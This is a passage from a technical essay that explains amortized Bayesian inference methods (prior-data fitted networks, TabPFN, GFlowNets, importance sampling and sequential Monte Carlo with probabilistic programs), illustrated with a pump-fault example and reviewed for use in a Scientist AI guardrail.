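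Neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulated pairs of a fault and the log it produces. The network takes a log as input, outputs a probability for each fault, and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the fault the simulator used. The expected score is highest when these probabilities match how often each fault occurs among simulations that produce that log, so the optimum is the posterior. Because the simulator draws the faults, including ones to which the network currently gives little probability, the expected loss (the negative of the score) equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant, and it heavily penalises leaving out a possible fault.

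The computer can then restart each simulated pump. Of the 2,000 pumps with the matching log, 950 burst: 450 with cracked casings, 200 with faulty sensors and 300 with blocked outlets. This is a fraction of 0.475. A network trained only to predict bursts from logs would learn this fraction without representing the list of faults.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a general method, the prior-data fitted network (PFN). Their training loop draws a whole dataset from the prior, hides some of its values and gives the rest, D, to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each hidden value y with known features x, the network outputs probabilities q(y | x, D), and its loss is −log q(y | x, D). Over many simulations with the same D and x, y occurs with frequency p(y | x, D), the posterior predictive. The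 expected loss is therefore

−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the uncertainty about y that even a perfect forecaster would have, and the network cannot change it. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so a network flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive minimizes its loss by outputting that distribution. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network takes a new dataset as input, much as a language model uses examples in its prompt.

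MCMC and variational inference need to calculate a theory's weight, whereas a PFN needs only a program that generates examples. Training a PFN also creates almost no incentive to influence outcomes, because the simulator fixes each hidden value before the network predicts it, and no answer can change the value used for scoring.

A PFN's output is convenient, but it contains only the average prediction across theories. A veto on risky actions that considers each plausible theory requires the individual predictions, such as T1's 0.9 probability of a burst. Neural posterior estimation would keep that information.

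Simulators can also build in assumptions that their designers did not intend. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that under common PFN priors the features in a question count as evidence about the theory. For example, if simulated pumps with blocked outlets tend to have high pressure, asking about a restart at high pressure makes a blocked outlet more probable before anyone has observed the real pump's pressure. The effect vanishes as accumulating data show which theory is right, but if the prior excludes the true process, the effect can make predictions worse. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the simulator implies a prior about a causal effect that biases the estimate.

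### How close trained networks come

The proof describes the optimum but doesn't establish how close training gets to it. Müller and colleagues first tested Gaussian processes, a class of random functions whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the right answer than either standard method and ran at least 1,000 times faster than the MCMC method. On small real datasets with 30 labelled examples each, its average calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.066 for XGBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees.

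*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) made the test more realistic, with the kind of irregular, correlated data on which current PFNs train and a much stronger MCMC reference that ran 24 chains per problem. The reference performed slightly better than the network, and most of the difference came from a small share of inputs.

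For the priors behind full-scale PFNs, no reference answer is available, so the researchers trained several networks independently and compared them. More simulated data cut one component of the error 30- to 50-fold. However, small networks still disagreed about the most probable answer 9.1% of the time with about 10,000 training datasets, and adding more only reduced this to 7.6%. Making the networks six times larger reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. The remaining errors probably occur in cases that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the loss. Averaging several networks improved the predictions, but it cannot remove an error that all the networks share, and comparing the networks cannot detect such an error.

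In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, an abstract about a related method, Bengio expects the approximation error to go to zero as the network gets larger and trains for longer. The results of Hülskamp and colleagues are compatible with that limit, but at the sizes they tested, the remaining error was shrinking very slowly. How well a guardrail works would depend heavily on that remaining error, because catastrophic hazards are rare under any sensible prior.

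### From a thousand rows to a million

The largest success of the simulation route is TabPFN, a series of PFNs for tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a version trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets. To make each dataset, a program draws a random causal graph and assigns a rule to each link, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. It sends random noise through the graph once per row, then picks some points in the graph as columns and one as the value to predict. The graphs have the same general form as the causal models in Bengio's design. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

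Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where the worst method for each dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and still outperformed methods tuned for four hours. It was slower in use, however, taking 0.2 seconds for a single prediction from a table of 10,000 rows, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost. The researchers recommended other methods for larger tables.

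That limit has since loosened considerably. Prior Labs, the company that develops the series, describes the change in two 2026 reports, *TabPFN-3* (May) and *TabPFN-3.5* (September).

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (*Nature*) | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
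| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 at full length | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

On TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 beat TabFM, which Google researchers announced in June (Kong and Das, 2026, *Introducing TabFM*), by 84 Elo points. That lead corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons, and TabPFN-3.5 took a tenth of the time. It also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional models, by 130 points. The largest version of TabPFN-3.5 is still much smaller than a modern language model.

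Performance is less impressive when new cases differ in kind from the old ones. *Beyond IID* (2026), several of whose authors work for Prior Labs, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Some datasets were grouped, meaning that the test cases came from, for example, a hospital absent from the training data. Models such as TabPFN did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional methods beat them on grouped data and larger tables. A statistical analysis that included TabPFN-3 found that only grouping and large size clearly hurt these models after controlling for other dataset properties.

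TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reports that it matches the best rivals on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows, although in some cases the company let it use group labels that the benchmark normally removes. On the full benchmark, tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large data. Medical records also remain difficult. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored lower than XGBoost on two sets of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792) but higher on several smaller medical datasets.

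### Can anyone simulate the world?

TabPFN was trained only on random graphs, yet it can be used on a surprisingly wide range of problems. In November 2026, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* applied its two latest versions to substances such as explosives without retraining or a simulator of explosives. A network can evidently learn a general method of inference from artificial problems and use it on real ones.

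In principle the same approach could work for the Predictor, since its prior is easy to simulate. A computer can choose each bit of a program at random and run the result, and Müller and colleagues mention random code as a possible prior. But almost all the worlds this produces would be nothing like ours. If a theory of L bits has a prior of 2^−L, a particular 40-bit theory turns up about once in a trillion draws, and a theory of waterworks, let alone of hospitals and governments, would need vastly more than 40 bits. The simulated problems don't have to match the real ones exactly, as TabPFN shows, but they do have to resemble them in structure.

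Tables meet this condition because a table of hospital data has the same form as one generated from a random graph. Even so, people have had to supply missing structure by hand. After benchmarks showed that an earlier generation of models handled grouped data badly, engineers revised the prior, and the simulator for TabPFN-3.5 now generates more realistic grouped data. For a guardrail, the worry is that the prior omits a hazard no one has noticed yet, for which there may be no benchmark.

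Real data can replace some of the simulated data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists Real-TabPFN, a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic tables and then on real ones. Training a network to predict hidden words in real documents extends the idea to text. However, a network can only be trained to predict what the data contain. If no record establishes whether a compound is poisonous, a prediction about that can't be scored, and the network learns to predict what people write about the compound. In a simulation, the truth about everything is available, including which imaginary witnesses are lying. A toy simulation would therefore be a good place to test whether a network learns to infer truth from contextualized reports, but success there would not show that the skill transfers to real documents.

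PFNs already work well for questions with a clear format and a believable simulator, such as forecasting pump failures from maintenance tables, and a scaffold could query one for these. They are a poor candidate for the whole Predictor. Variational inference scores theories against the one real dataset, so it needs no imaginary worlds, but its training has to find the theories that deserve weight. In the same abstract, Bengio presents GFlowNets as an extension of amortized variational inference that can also learn from theories proposed by another, more exploratory process.

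## Training a sampler of explanations with GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in small steps and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive score called its reward. The first GFlowNets, in 2021, assembled candidate drug molecules from chemical building blocks. If the objects are theories and the reward is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior. Like variational inference, it works from the real data and doesn't require the value of Z in advance.

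### Dividing the flow

The engineer's codes for the three faults (0, 10 and 11) can be used to construct the theories bit by bit. Construction starts from an empty string, the initial state, and each action adds one bit. Writing 0 completes T1. Writing 1 leads to an unfinished state, from which a second bit completes T2 or T3. A trajectory is a route from the empty string to a finished theory, and the forward policy is the probabilities the network uses to choose its actions.

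*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares the process to water running through pipes. Suppose each theory must receive a flow equal to its reward, which is 0.05 for T1, 0.10 for T2 and 0.05 for T3. Then 0.20 units must enter at the start, with 0.05 going to T1 and 0.15 to the branch leading to T2 and T3. Dividing each flow by the total flow leaving the same state gives the forward policy.

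| State | Action | Flow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Write 0, completing T1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Empty string | Write 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Write 0, completing T2 | 0.10 | 2/3 |
| 1 | Write 1, completing T3 | 0.05 | 1/3 |

The sampler therefore produces T1 with probability 0.25, T2 with probability 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and T3 with probability 0.25. These probabilities match the posterior. Averaging the chance of a burst over many samples gives the right forecast, 0.475. A system trained to maximize reward would always output T2 and forecast 0.2.

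The engineer can fill in the flows by hand when there are only three theories. In a large space, the flow into an early branch is the total reward of all the theories on that branch, which is as hard to compute as Z, so the network has to learn the right proportions from sample trajectories.

### The trajectory balance loss

The network can reach many theories by more than one route. If a theory may contain several faults and the network adds them one at a time, it can reach "cracked casing and faulty sensor" in two orders. The backward policy accounts for this by assigning a probability to each state that could have come just before the current one, such as 1/2 for each of the two single-fault states here. In the pump's tree, every state has only one predecessor, so all the backward probabilities are 1.

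When the flows are correct, there are two ways to calculate the probability of a trajectory τ that ends in theory x. One is to multiply the forward probabilities along the route, which gives P_F(τ). The other is to take the probability of x, R(x)/Z, and multiply it by the backward probabilities along the route, P_B(τ | x). Setting the two equal and multiplying by Z gives

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x).

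Whitammer and colleagues train the network to satisfy this equation by minimizing the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

Loss(τ) = [log (Z × P_F(τ)) − log (R(x) × P_B(τ | x))]².

Z is a trainable number here, and its starting value can be any positive number. An untrained network that sets Z to 1 and chooses each bit by a coin flip has a loss of (log (0.25/0.10))² = 0.84 for T2 and (log (0.5/0.05))² = 5.3 for T1. With the policy in the table and Z = 0.20, the loss is zero for all three theories.

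Conversely, zero loss on every trajectory guarantees correct sampling. When the equation is summed over all trajectories that end at x, the forward probabilities sum to P(x), the total probability of producing x, and the backward probabilities sum to 1. So Z × P(x) = R(x), as required. Training also yields an estimate of Z.

Earlier GFlowNet losses compared flows at single states or single steps, so information about a reward at the end of a long route spread back slowly. Trajectory balance corrects the whole route at once, although its gradients can be noisier. Whitammer and colleagues tested the methods on designing antimicrobial peptides and compared the 100 best samples from each. Trajectory balance's samples had an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the earlier losses and 0.80 for soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. They were also more than twice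 as varied as soft actor-critic's samples.

### Training on theories from elsewhere

In variational inference, drawing theories from anywhere other than q changes the optimum unless the builder reweights them. Trajectory balance avoids this because it sets a separate condition for every trajectory, and a flexible enough network can meet all the conditions at once. How often training samples each trajectory then affects the speed of learning but not the optimum, provided that every trajectory has some chance of being sampled. A builder can therefore mix the network's own samples with random theories, samples stored from earlier in training, or theories that scientists have proposed.

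Much of the advantage disappears if the network trains only on its own samples. Whitammer and colleagues proved that in this case the average update to the forward policy points in the same direction as the update that reduces the reverse KL divergence, provided the backward policy is fixed. A GFlowNet trained this way can therefore drop theories just as variational inference does.

In the pump example, this problem may not show up in the loss at all. Suppose the network never writes 0 as its first bit, so training never visits T1. The network settles on 2/3 for T2, 1/3 for T3 and Z = 0.15. Z × P_F is then 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10 for T2 and 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05 for T3, both equal to the rewards. The loss is exactly zero on everything the network visits, but the forecast is again too low, at 0.33. If the network still wrote 0 once in a thousand tries, a visit to T1 would produce a loss of about 34,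 a very strong signal to correct the policy. But reaching T1 would take about a thousand samples, and in a realistic space the missing theory could be many unlikely steps away.

According to Bengio, a GFlowNet builds each theory from scratch, so it doesn't have to move slowly between distant good theories the way MCMC does, but it needs an exploratory training policy to discover those theories. The network may also generalize from theories it has seen to similar ones it hasn't. Whitammer and colleagues tested their method on grids with rewards concentrated near the corners, and it learned the right distribution. However, these grids had only 4,096 cells and training could use up to a million trajectories, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform in spaces too large to search exhaustively.

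*Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that simple exploration can also fail, because occasional random actions may keep leading a GFlowNet back to a region it has already learned, so that it misrepresents other probable regions. Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found to their surprise that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on samples from other policies. The theorem about the optimum still holds, but a real network has limited capacity and training time, so the choice of training samples determines where its errors occur.

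### Sampling causal graphs

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis et al., 2022) introduced DAG-GFlowNet, which is probably the published method most similar to the Predictor's search for theories. Its theories are causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The network starts from a graph with no arrows, adds one at a time, and can stop at any point. The software blocks any arrow that would close a loop. The reward is the graph's prior times its marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood of the data over the possible strengths of the arrows.

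With five variables there are only 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 randomly generated problems with 100 observations each, and the network's estimates of the probability of each arrow and each longer causal path matched the exact values very closely. With 20 variables there are about 10^72 graphs, too many to enumerate, so the researchers could only compare the samples with the graph that had generated the data. On that comparison, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and variational methods. It was still competitive with 50 variables, but its results varied more, partly because the network did not fit the balance conditions well.

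On real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, the researchers scored how well each method distinguished accepted causal links from absent ones, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. With 853 observations, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541 and no other method scored above 0.548. With 5,400 observations, including experiments that disturbed particular proteins, it scored 0.700, ahead of an MCMC method at 0.665. The exact posterior scored 0.816. For 11 variables, an exact method can calculate the probability of single arrows, though it doesn't provide samples of whole graphs. The approximation therefore lost a good part of the information available from the data, even with only 11 variables.

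The protein data also gave an example of mode dropping. BCD Nets, a variational method, returned only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. DAG-GFlowNet's samples covered many graphs, including sets of graphs that cannot be distinguished using the data.

More data made DAG-GFlowNet harder to train, because it makes the posterior more sharply peaked, and adding one arrow can then change a graph's reward enormously. In the pump example, T2 has twice the weight of T1 after one log, but about 6 × 10^29 times the weight after fifty independent logs with the same likelihoods. Scaling down the log rewards, the usual remedy for large numbers, would flatten the posterior and so change the target. Deleu and colleagues suggest approaching the true rewards gradually during training. This problem matters for Scientist AI, which would learn from a far larger dataset.

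Two later papers, *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) and *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), infer how each cause acts as well as which arrows exist. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) proposed using such posteriors to choose the experiments that would reduce uncertainty most. But DAG-GFlowNet relies on formulas that give a graph's marginal likelihood directly. Theories about the wider world have no such formula, so even computing the reward would require another approximation.

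### Sampling chains of reasoning

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats the sentences of reasoning between a question and its answer as the latent variable. A language model supplies both a prior, the probability of the reasoning given the question, and a likelihood, the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning. A second copy of the model learns to sample reasoning with probability proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood. Because the model generates text from left to right, there is only one way to build each passage.

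In their simplest test, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had to generate a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward, taught the model to give valid numbers but didn't remove the bias, since every valid number earned the same reward.

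In a harder test, GPT-J had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepted only two at a time. It trained on problems with three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 worked examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
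| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The GFlowNet started with 50 worked solutions and could also learn from 1,000 problems with answers but no worked solutions, which may explain part of its lead over supervised training. PPO found strings that scored highly under the language model but did not call the calculator properly.

The advantage was smaller when labelled data were plentiful. In classifying sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion, the GFlowNet reached 71.4% accuracy with 10 labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning, and 81.1% compared with 69.1% with 20. With 50 examples it was slightly behind, at 87.7% compared with 89.7%. In another task, the model had to fill in a missing sentence in a story, taking account of the ending. GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4 on average and those from supervised training 2.7.

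Current models can do these tasks without special training, so the results now matter mainly as a comparison of methods. The posterior being sampled is also defined by the language model's own probabilities. If the model assigns high probability to a bad argument as a route to the answer, an accurate sampler will produce that argument often. Hu and colleagues therefore say that their method improves inference but does not change the model's knowledge, hallucinations or miscalibration. They also call exploration an open problem.

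Other researchers have since used GFlowNet training for mathematical reasoning and for finding varied prompts that make a model misbehave, and systems such as FlowRL and GFlowRL have applied related objectives to larger models. In *GFlowPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used models of 2 to 11 billion parameters to search for good prompts. Their method averaged 78.7% accuracy on six text classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best rival. They replaced the likelihood with a count of correct training answers, because the likelihood was a poor guide to accuracy on new questions. This made the search better, but its target is no longer the posterior that Bayes' rule would give. Learning Z also made training unstable, so they estimated it from each batch of samples.

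### The equivalence with reinforcement learning

The GFlowNet terms "policy", "action" and "reward" come from reinforcement learning, and the connection is exact. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of the policy's choices. In a tree, if the reward for finishing theory x is log R(x), the objective is the average of log R(x) − log q(x), where q(x) is the probability of producing x. This is the ELBO, which is highest when q is the posterior.

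The weight on the entropy bonus has to be right. Halving it effectively squares every R(x), which raises T2's probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the forecast to 0.38, below the engineer's limit. As the weight approaches zero, the policy becomes a pure reward maximizer.

Researchers recognized the equivalence for trees from the beginning but thought it held only for trees. When several routes lead to the same theory, entropy-regularized reinforcement learning gives each route the theory's full weight, so a second route to T2 would double T2's weight and again produce a forecast of 0.38. The bias can be much larger in causal graphs. A graph with ten arrows can be built by 10! (about 3.6 million) routes, one for each order in which the arrows can be added, so it would get about 3.6 million times its proper weight.

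*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proved that a corrected reward removes the bias. At each step, the policy receives the logarithm of the backward probability, and at the end it receives log R(x). If T2 has two equally likely backward routes, each now has a weight of 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05, and the two sum to the correct 0.10. The paper also found that, with this correction, standard entropy-regularized algorithms could match or outperform established GFlowNet methods.

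*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) extended the proof to rewards that arrive during construction. It also showed that trajectory balance, with the corrected reward, is equivalent to path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. Builders can therefore use decades of reinforcement learning research on exploration and stable training. The equivalence also means that calling a system a GFlowNet is no evidence that it lacks goals. Any argument that it lacks them has to rest on where the reward comes from.

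### When training reaches the right distribution

A GFlowNet is guaranteed to sample correctly only if its loss is zero everywhere, which no large network achieves. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same error in flow can distort the sampled distribution more if it occurs near the start of construction than near the end, because an early error affects every theory that can be built from that point.

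Some networks cannot represent the right policy. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, which can fail to distinguish two possible new links even when adding them would produce different graphs. In one test, the target probabilities of two such graphs were 0.1 and 0.9, but the standard network assigned 0.5 to each, and more training did not help. Giving the network the graph that each action would produce as an input solved the problem.

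da Silva and colleagues also found that common measures of success can be badly misleading. Many papers count how many high-reward objects a GFlowNet finds, or compare the average reward of its samples with the expected average. The researchers tested two variants that did not force the final flows to equal the rewards, and so had no guarantee of correct sampling. Both variants scored 100% on the average-reward measure. A trajectory balance network, which was much closer to the true distribution, scored 94% on one task and 81% on another.

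They proposed a better test, which takes small groups of objects and checks whether the sampler gives them the right relative probabilities. Its results correlated with the true error at 0.99 and 0.90 on two tasks, and it ran up to a thousand times faster than computing that error. The results still depend on which objects are in the groups. In the pump example, a network that has lost T1 gives T2 and T3 exactly the right ratio, so the test detects the failure only if a group includes T1.

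A group at Tsinghua University made the role of coverage precise in October 2026. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, consider the distance between the sampler's distribution q and the target p, measured by adding the forward and reverse KL divergences. For trajectory balance, their bound is

KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ≤ c × √(C × L).

L is the average loss over the training trajectories, and c is at most 2. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across trajectories, of a trajectory's share of the total disagreement between the forward and backward flows to its share of the training samples. When training never visits T1, that theory accounts for half of the disagreement but none of the samples, so C is infinite and even a loss of zero gives no guarantee.

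The paper proves that, with good coverage and some standard smoothness assumptions, the bound on the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps, so four times as many steps halve it. The bound stops shrinking at a level that depends on what the network can represent. If training visits a trajectory a million times less often than its share of the disagreement warrants, the loss has to be a million times smaller to give the same guarantee. Nobody can compute C for a realistic problem, because that requires knowing where the sampler is wrong. A low training loss for the Predictor would therefore be good evidence about the kinds of theories that training had explored, but very little evidence about a hazard that no one had thought to propose.

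## Writing explanations as probabilistic programs

Every sample from a GFlowNet counts equally in the forecast, so an error in the network's policy becomes an error in the forecast. A system can correct much of this error if it can also compute how well each sampled theory fits the data. Probabilistic programs make this possible because they are theories that a computer can both run and score.

### Simulators that accept evidence

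An ordinary simulator makes random choices and produces an outcome. A probabilistic program can also fix an outcome at the value that someone actually observed. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, call the two instructions "sample" and "observe". The pump example needs only four lines:

```
fault = sample(cracked casing: 0.5, faulty sensor: 0.25, blocked outlet: 0.25)
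observe(the engineer's log, given fault)
burst = sample(yes or no, given fault)
return burst
```

Each run draws a fault and a result. The second line gives the run a weight of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.2, which is the probability of the log under that fault. Over many runs, the weighted share of runs that end in a burst approaches 0.475, the posterior predictive probability of a burst. The engineer only has to describe how faults lead to logs and bursts, and general-purpose software does the inference.

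The same instructions can express much richer theories. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on a real image gives a probability for each possible string. One noisy image could be read as either "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY", and the posterior reflected that uncertainty. Some languages, called universal, also let the number of random choices vary between runs, so a program can first draw how many faults a pump has and then draw each one.

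### Correcting an imperfect proposal

Running the Captcha program at random would almost never reproduce a given image. Importance sampling instead draws theories from a proposal, a distribution that concentrates on promising ones, and corrects for this by giving each sampled theory T the importance weight w(T)/q(T). Here w(T) is again the theory's prior times its likelihood, and q(T) is its probability under the proposal.

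Suppose a network proposes the three faults with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Without weights, its forecast of a burst is 0.39, and the restart goes ahead. The table shows what weighting does to 1,000 draws.

| Theory | Draws | Weight of each draw | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, cracked casing | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 25% |
| T2, faulty sensor | 600 | 0.17 | 100 | 50% |
| T3, blocked outlet | 300 | 0.17 | 50 | 25% |

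The shares match the posterior, so the weighted forecast is 0.475. The network was wrong about T1 by more than half, but the weighting corrected the error.

Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, because a few draws have a large influence on it. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. Here it is 800, or 80% of the draws.

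Suppose the network proposes the faults with probabilities 0.01, 0.66 and 0.33. Draws of T1 have a weight of 5 and the others about 0.15, which gives an effective sample size of about 15%. In 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that T1 never comes up. The forecast is then 0.33, and the effective sample size computed from those draws is 100% because their weights are all equal. If T1 comes up twice, the forecast is 0.56.

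More draws solve this problem as long as the network proposes T1 occasionally. If it never does, no number of draws can recover T1, and the failure won't show up in the effective sample size. Even when the proposal covers every possibility, the number of draws needed can be impractically large. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) notes that the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal. At 20 nats, that means on the order of half a billion draws.

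### Learning the proposal

Le and colleagues train a neural network to make the proposals, a method they call inference compilation. They replace each "observe" with "sample", so that the program generates its own data. The network then learns to predict the program's random choices from the generated data. The loss is the forward KL, as in neural posterior estimation. This loss suits a proposal because it discourages leaving out causes. When real data arrive, the network proposes a value for each random choice, and importance weights correct the result.

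After training on about 16 million simulated examples, the method read between 91% and 99.9% of new simulated Captchas correctly across seven styles, taking under a tenth of a second for each. An earlier method that ran MCMC from scratch on each image took minutes.

However, it initially read fewer than 10% of real images from Wikipedia and Facebook. Le and colleagues had to adjust the program's assumptions about font sizes and noise several times to reach 81% on Wikipedia and 42% on Facebook. Importance weights could not have helped, because they correct the network towards the program's posterior, and the program was wrong. Le and colleagues therefore recommend making a program too broad rather than too narrow.

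### Resampling along the way

Importance sampling wastes effort when a long theory goes wrong early, because it computes the weight only at the end. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a population of partial theories, called particles. At each stage it extends every particle and updates its weight. It then resamples, drawing a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate promising particles and remove poor ones. Software often resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles.

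Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied this to text in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Loula and colleagues extended the system to code and other formal languages. The prior is the probability a language model gives to a passage, and the likelihood is a score from outside checks. In Loula and colleagues' data science task, for example, each particle was an unfinished Python program, and the system ran it on a test case after every new line to look for errors.

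The table gives average scores with 10 particles. The molecule score measures how drug-like a molecule is, and the others measure accuracy. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, except for data science, which used a 70-billion-parameter version and had no separate grammar check.

| Task | Model alone | With grammar check | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the goal of a plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
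| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data science code | 0.213 | – | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

Much of the improvement came from the checks that took more compute, such as running the code. Correcting the weights helped only modestly. Resampling helped on every task except database queries, and on three of the four tasks SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as importance sampling. A result's relative weight also correlated with its score, with correlations ranging from 0.37 for data science to 0.83 for molecules.

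Resampling can remove every copy of a theory before the evidence for it arrives. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to model human thinking. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to infer "numbers around 30", and keep that theory even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes late in the sequence, they infer multiples of three and ignore the 31. An SMC model with 70 particles reproduced both effects. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same answer in either order, so this sensitivity to order would be an error in a Predictor, even though it is what a model of people should reproduce.

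### Language models as authors

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to write the program. These models contain a great deal of scientific knowledge and can write code. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposed translating natural language into a probabilistic program made up of a model of the world, the evidence and a question. In 2024, Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman used a language model to propose and criticise statistical programs. A 2025 method by Justin Domke omitted the criticism step. As *AutoStan* (2026) describes it, a language model writes many candidate programs from an informal description, and the system averages their predictions using Bayesian weights.

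Language models propose theories efficiently. In a system built by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, each theory pairs an English description with a Python program. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood favours programs whose output matches the data. They tested the system on 250 list-processing rules that people had learned from examples. With five proposals at a time, it was far better than an earlier symbolic search with 500,000 proposals at predicting which rules people found hard. They avoided models trained to reason towards a single high-reward answer, because inference needs many plausible theories.

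*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park et al., 2026) adds experiments to the loop. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations, and SMC fits each one and computes its evidence, the probability it gives to the data after averaging over its unknown constants. The system averages the equations' predictions and picks the experiment that should be most informative. For example, a drug might slow an enzyme by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. The equations for these two mechanisms may both fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when that molecule is plentiful.

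On four simulated benchmarks, this system had lower final prediction errors than both Claude predicting directly and several agents built on Claude. It also recovered the exact equation more often. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers hid the variable names and task description, so Claude could not just recognise a textbook problem. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a similar design in which the language model can write whole probabilistic programs.

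In all these systems, the probabilities sum to 1 over the theories in the current pool. A theory with 99% of the probability may still be wrong, and more data will not add the right one to the pool. Yuh and colleagues partly address this by showing Claude where the current equations fail. If a straight line's errors follow a curve, Claude can propose a curved equation. Checking the errors can reveal that every theory fits badly, which relative probabilities alone cannot. But this requires measurements that expose the failure, and there are none for a hazard that has never occurred.

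### Counting the evidence once

Letting a language model see the data before it proposes theories improves its proposals but makes the weights easier to get wrong. Suppose a model has read the pump's log and proposes the three faults with exactly their posterior probabilities, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The correct weights are then all equal. If the system multiplies by the likelihood again, it counts the log twice, so T2's probability rises to 0.73 and the forecast falls to 0.34.

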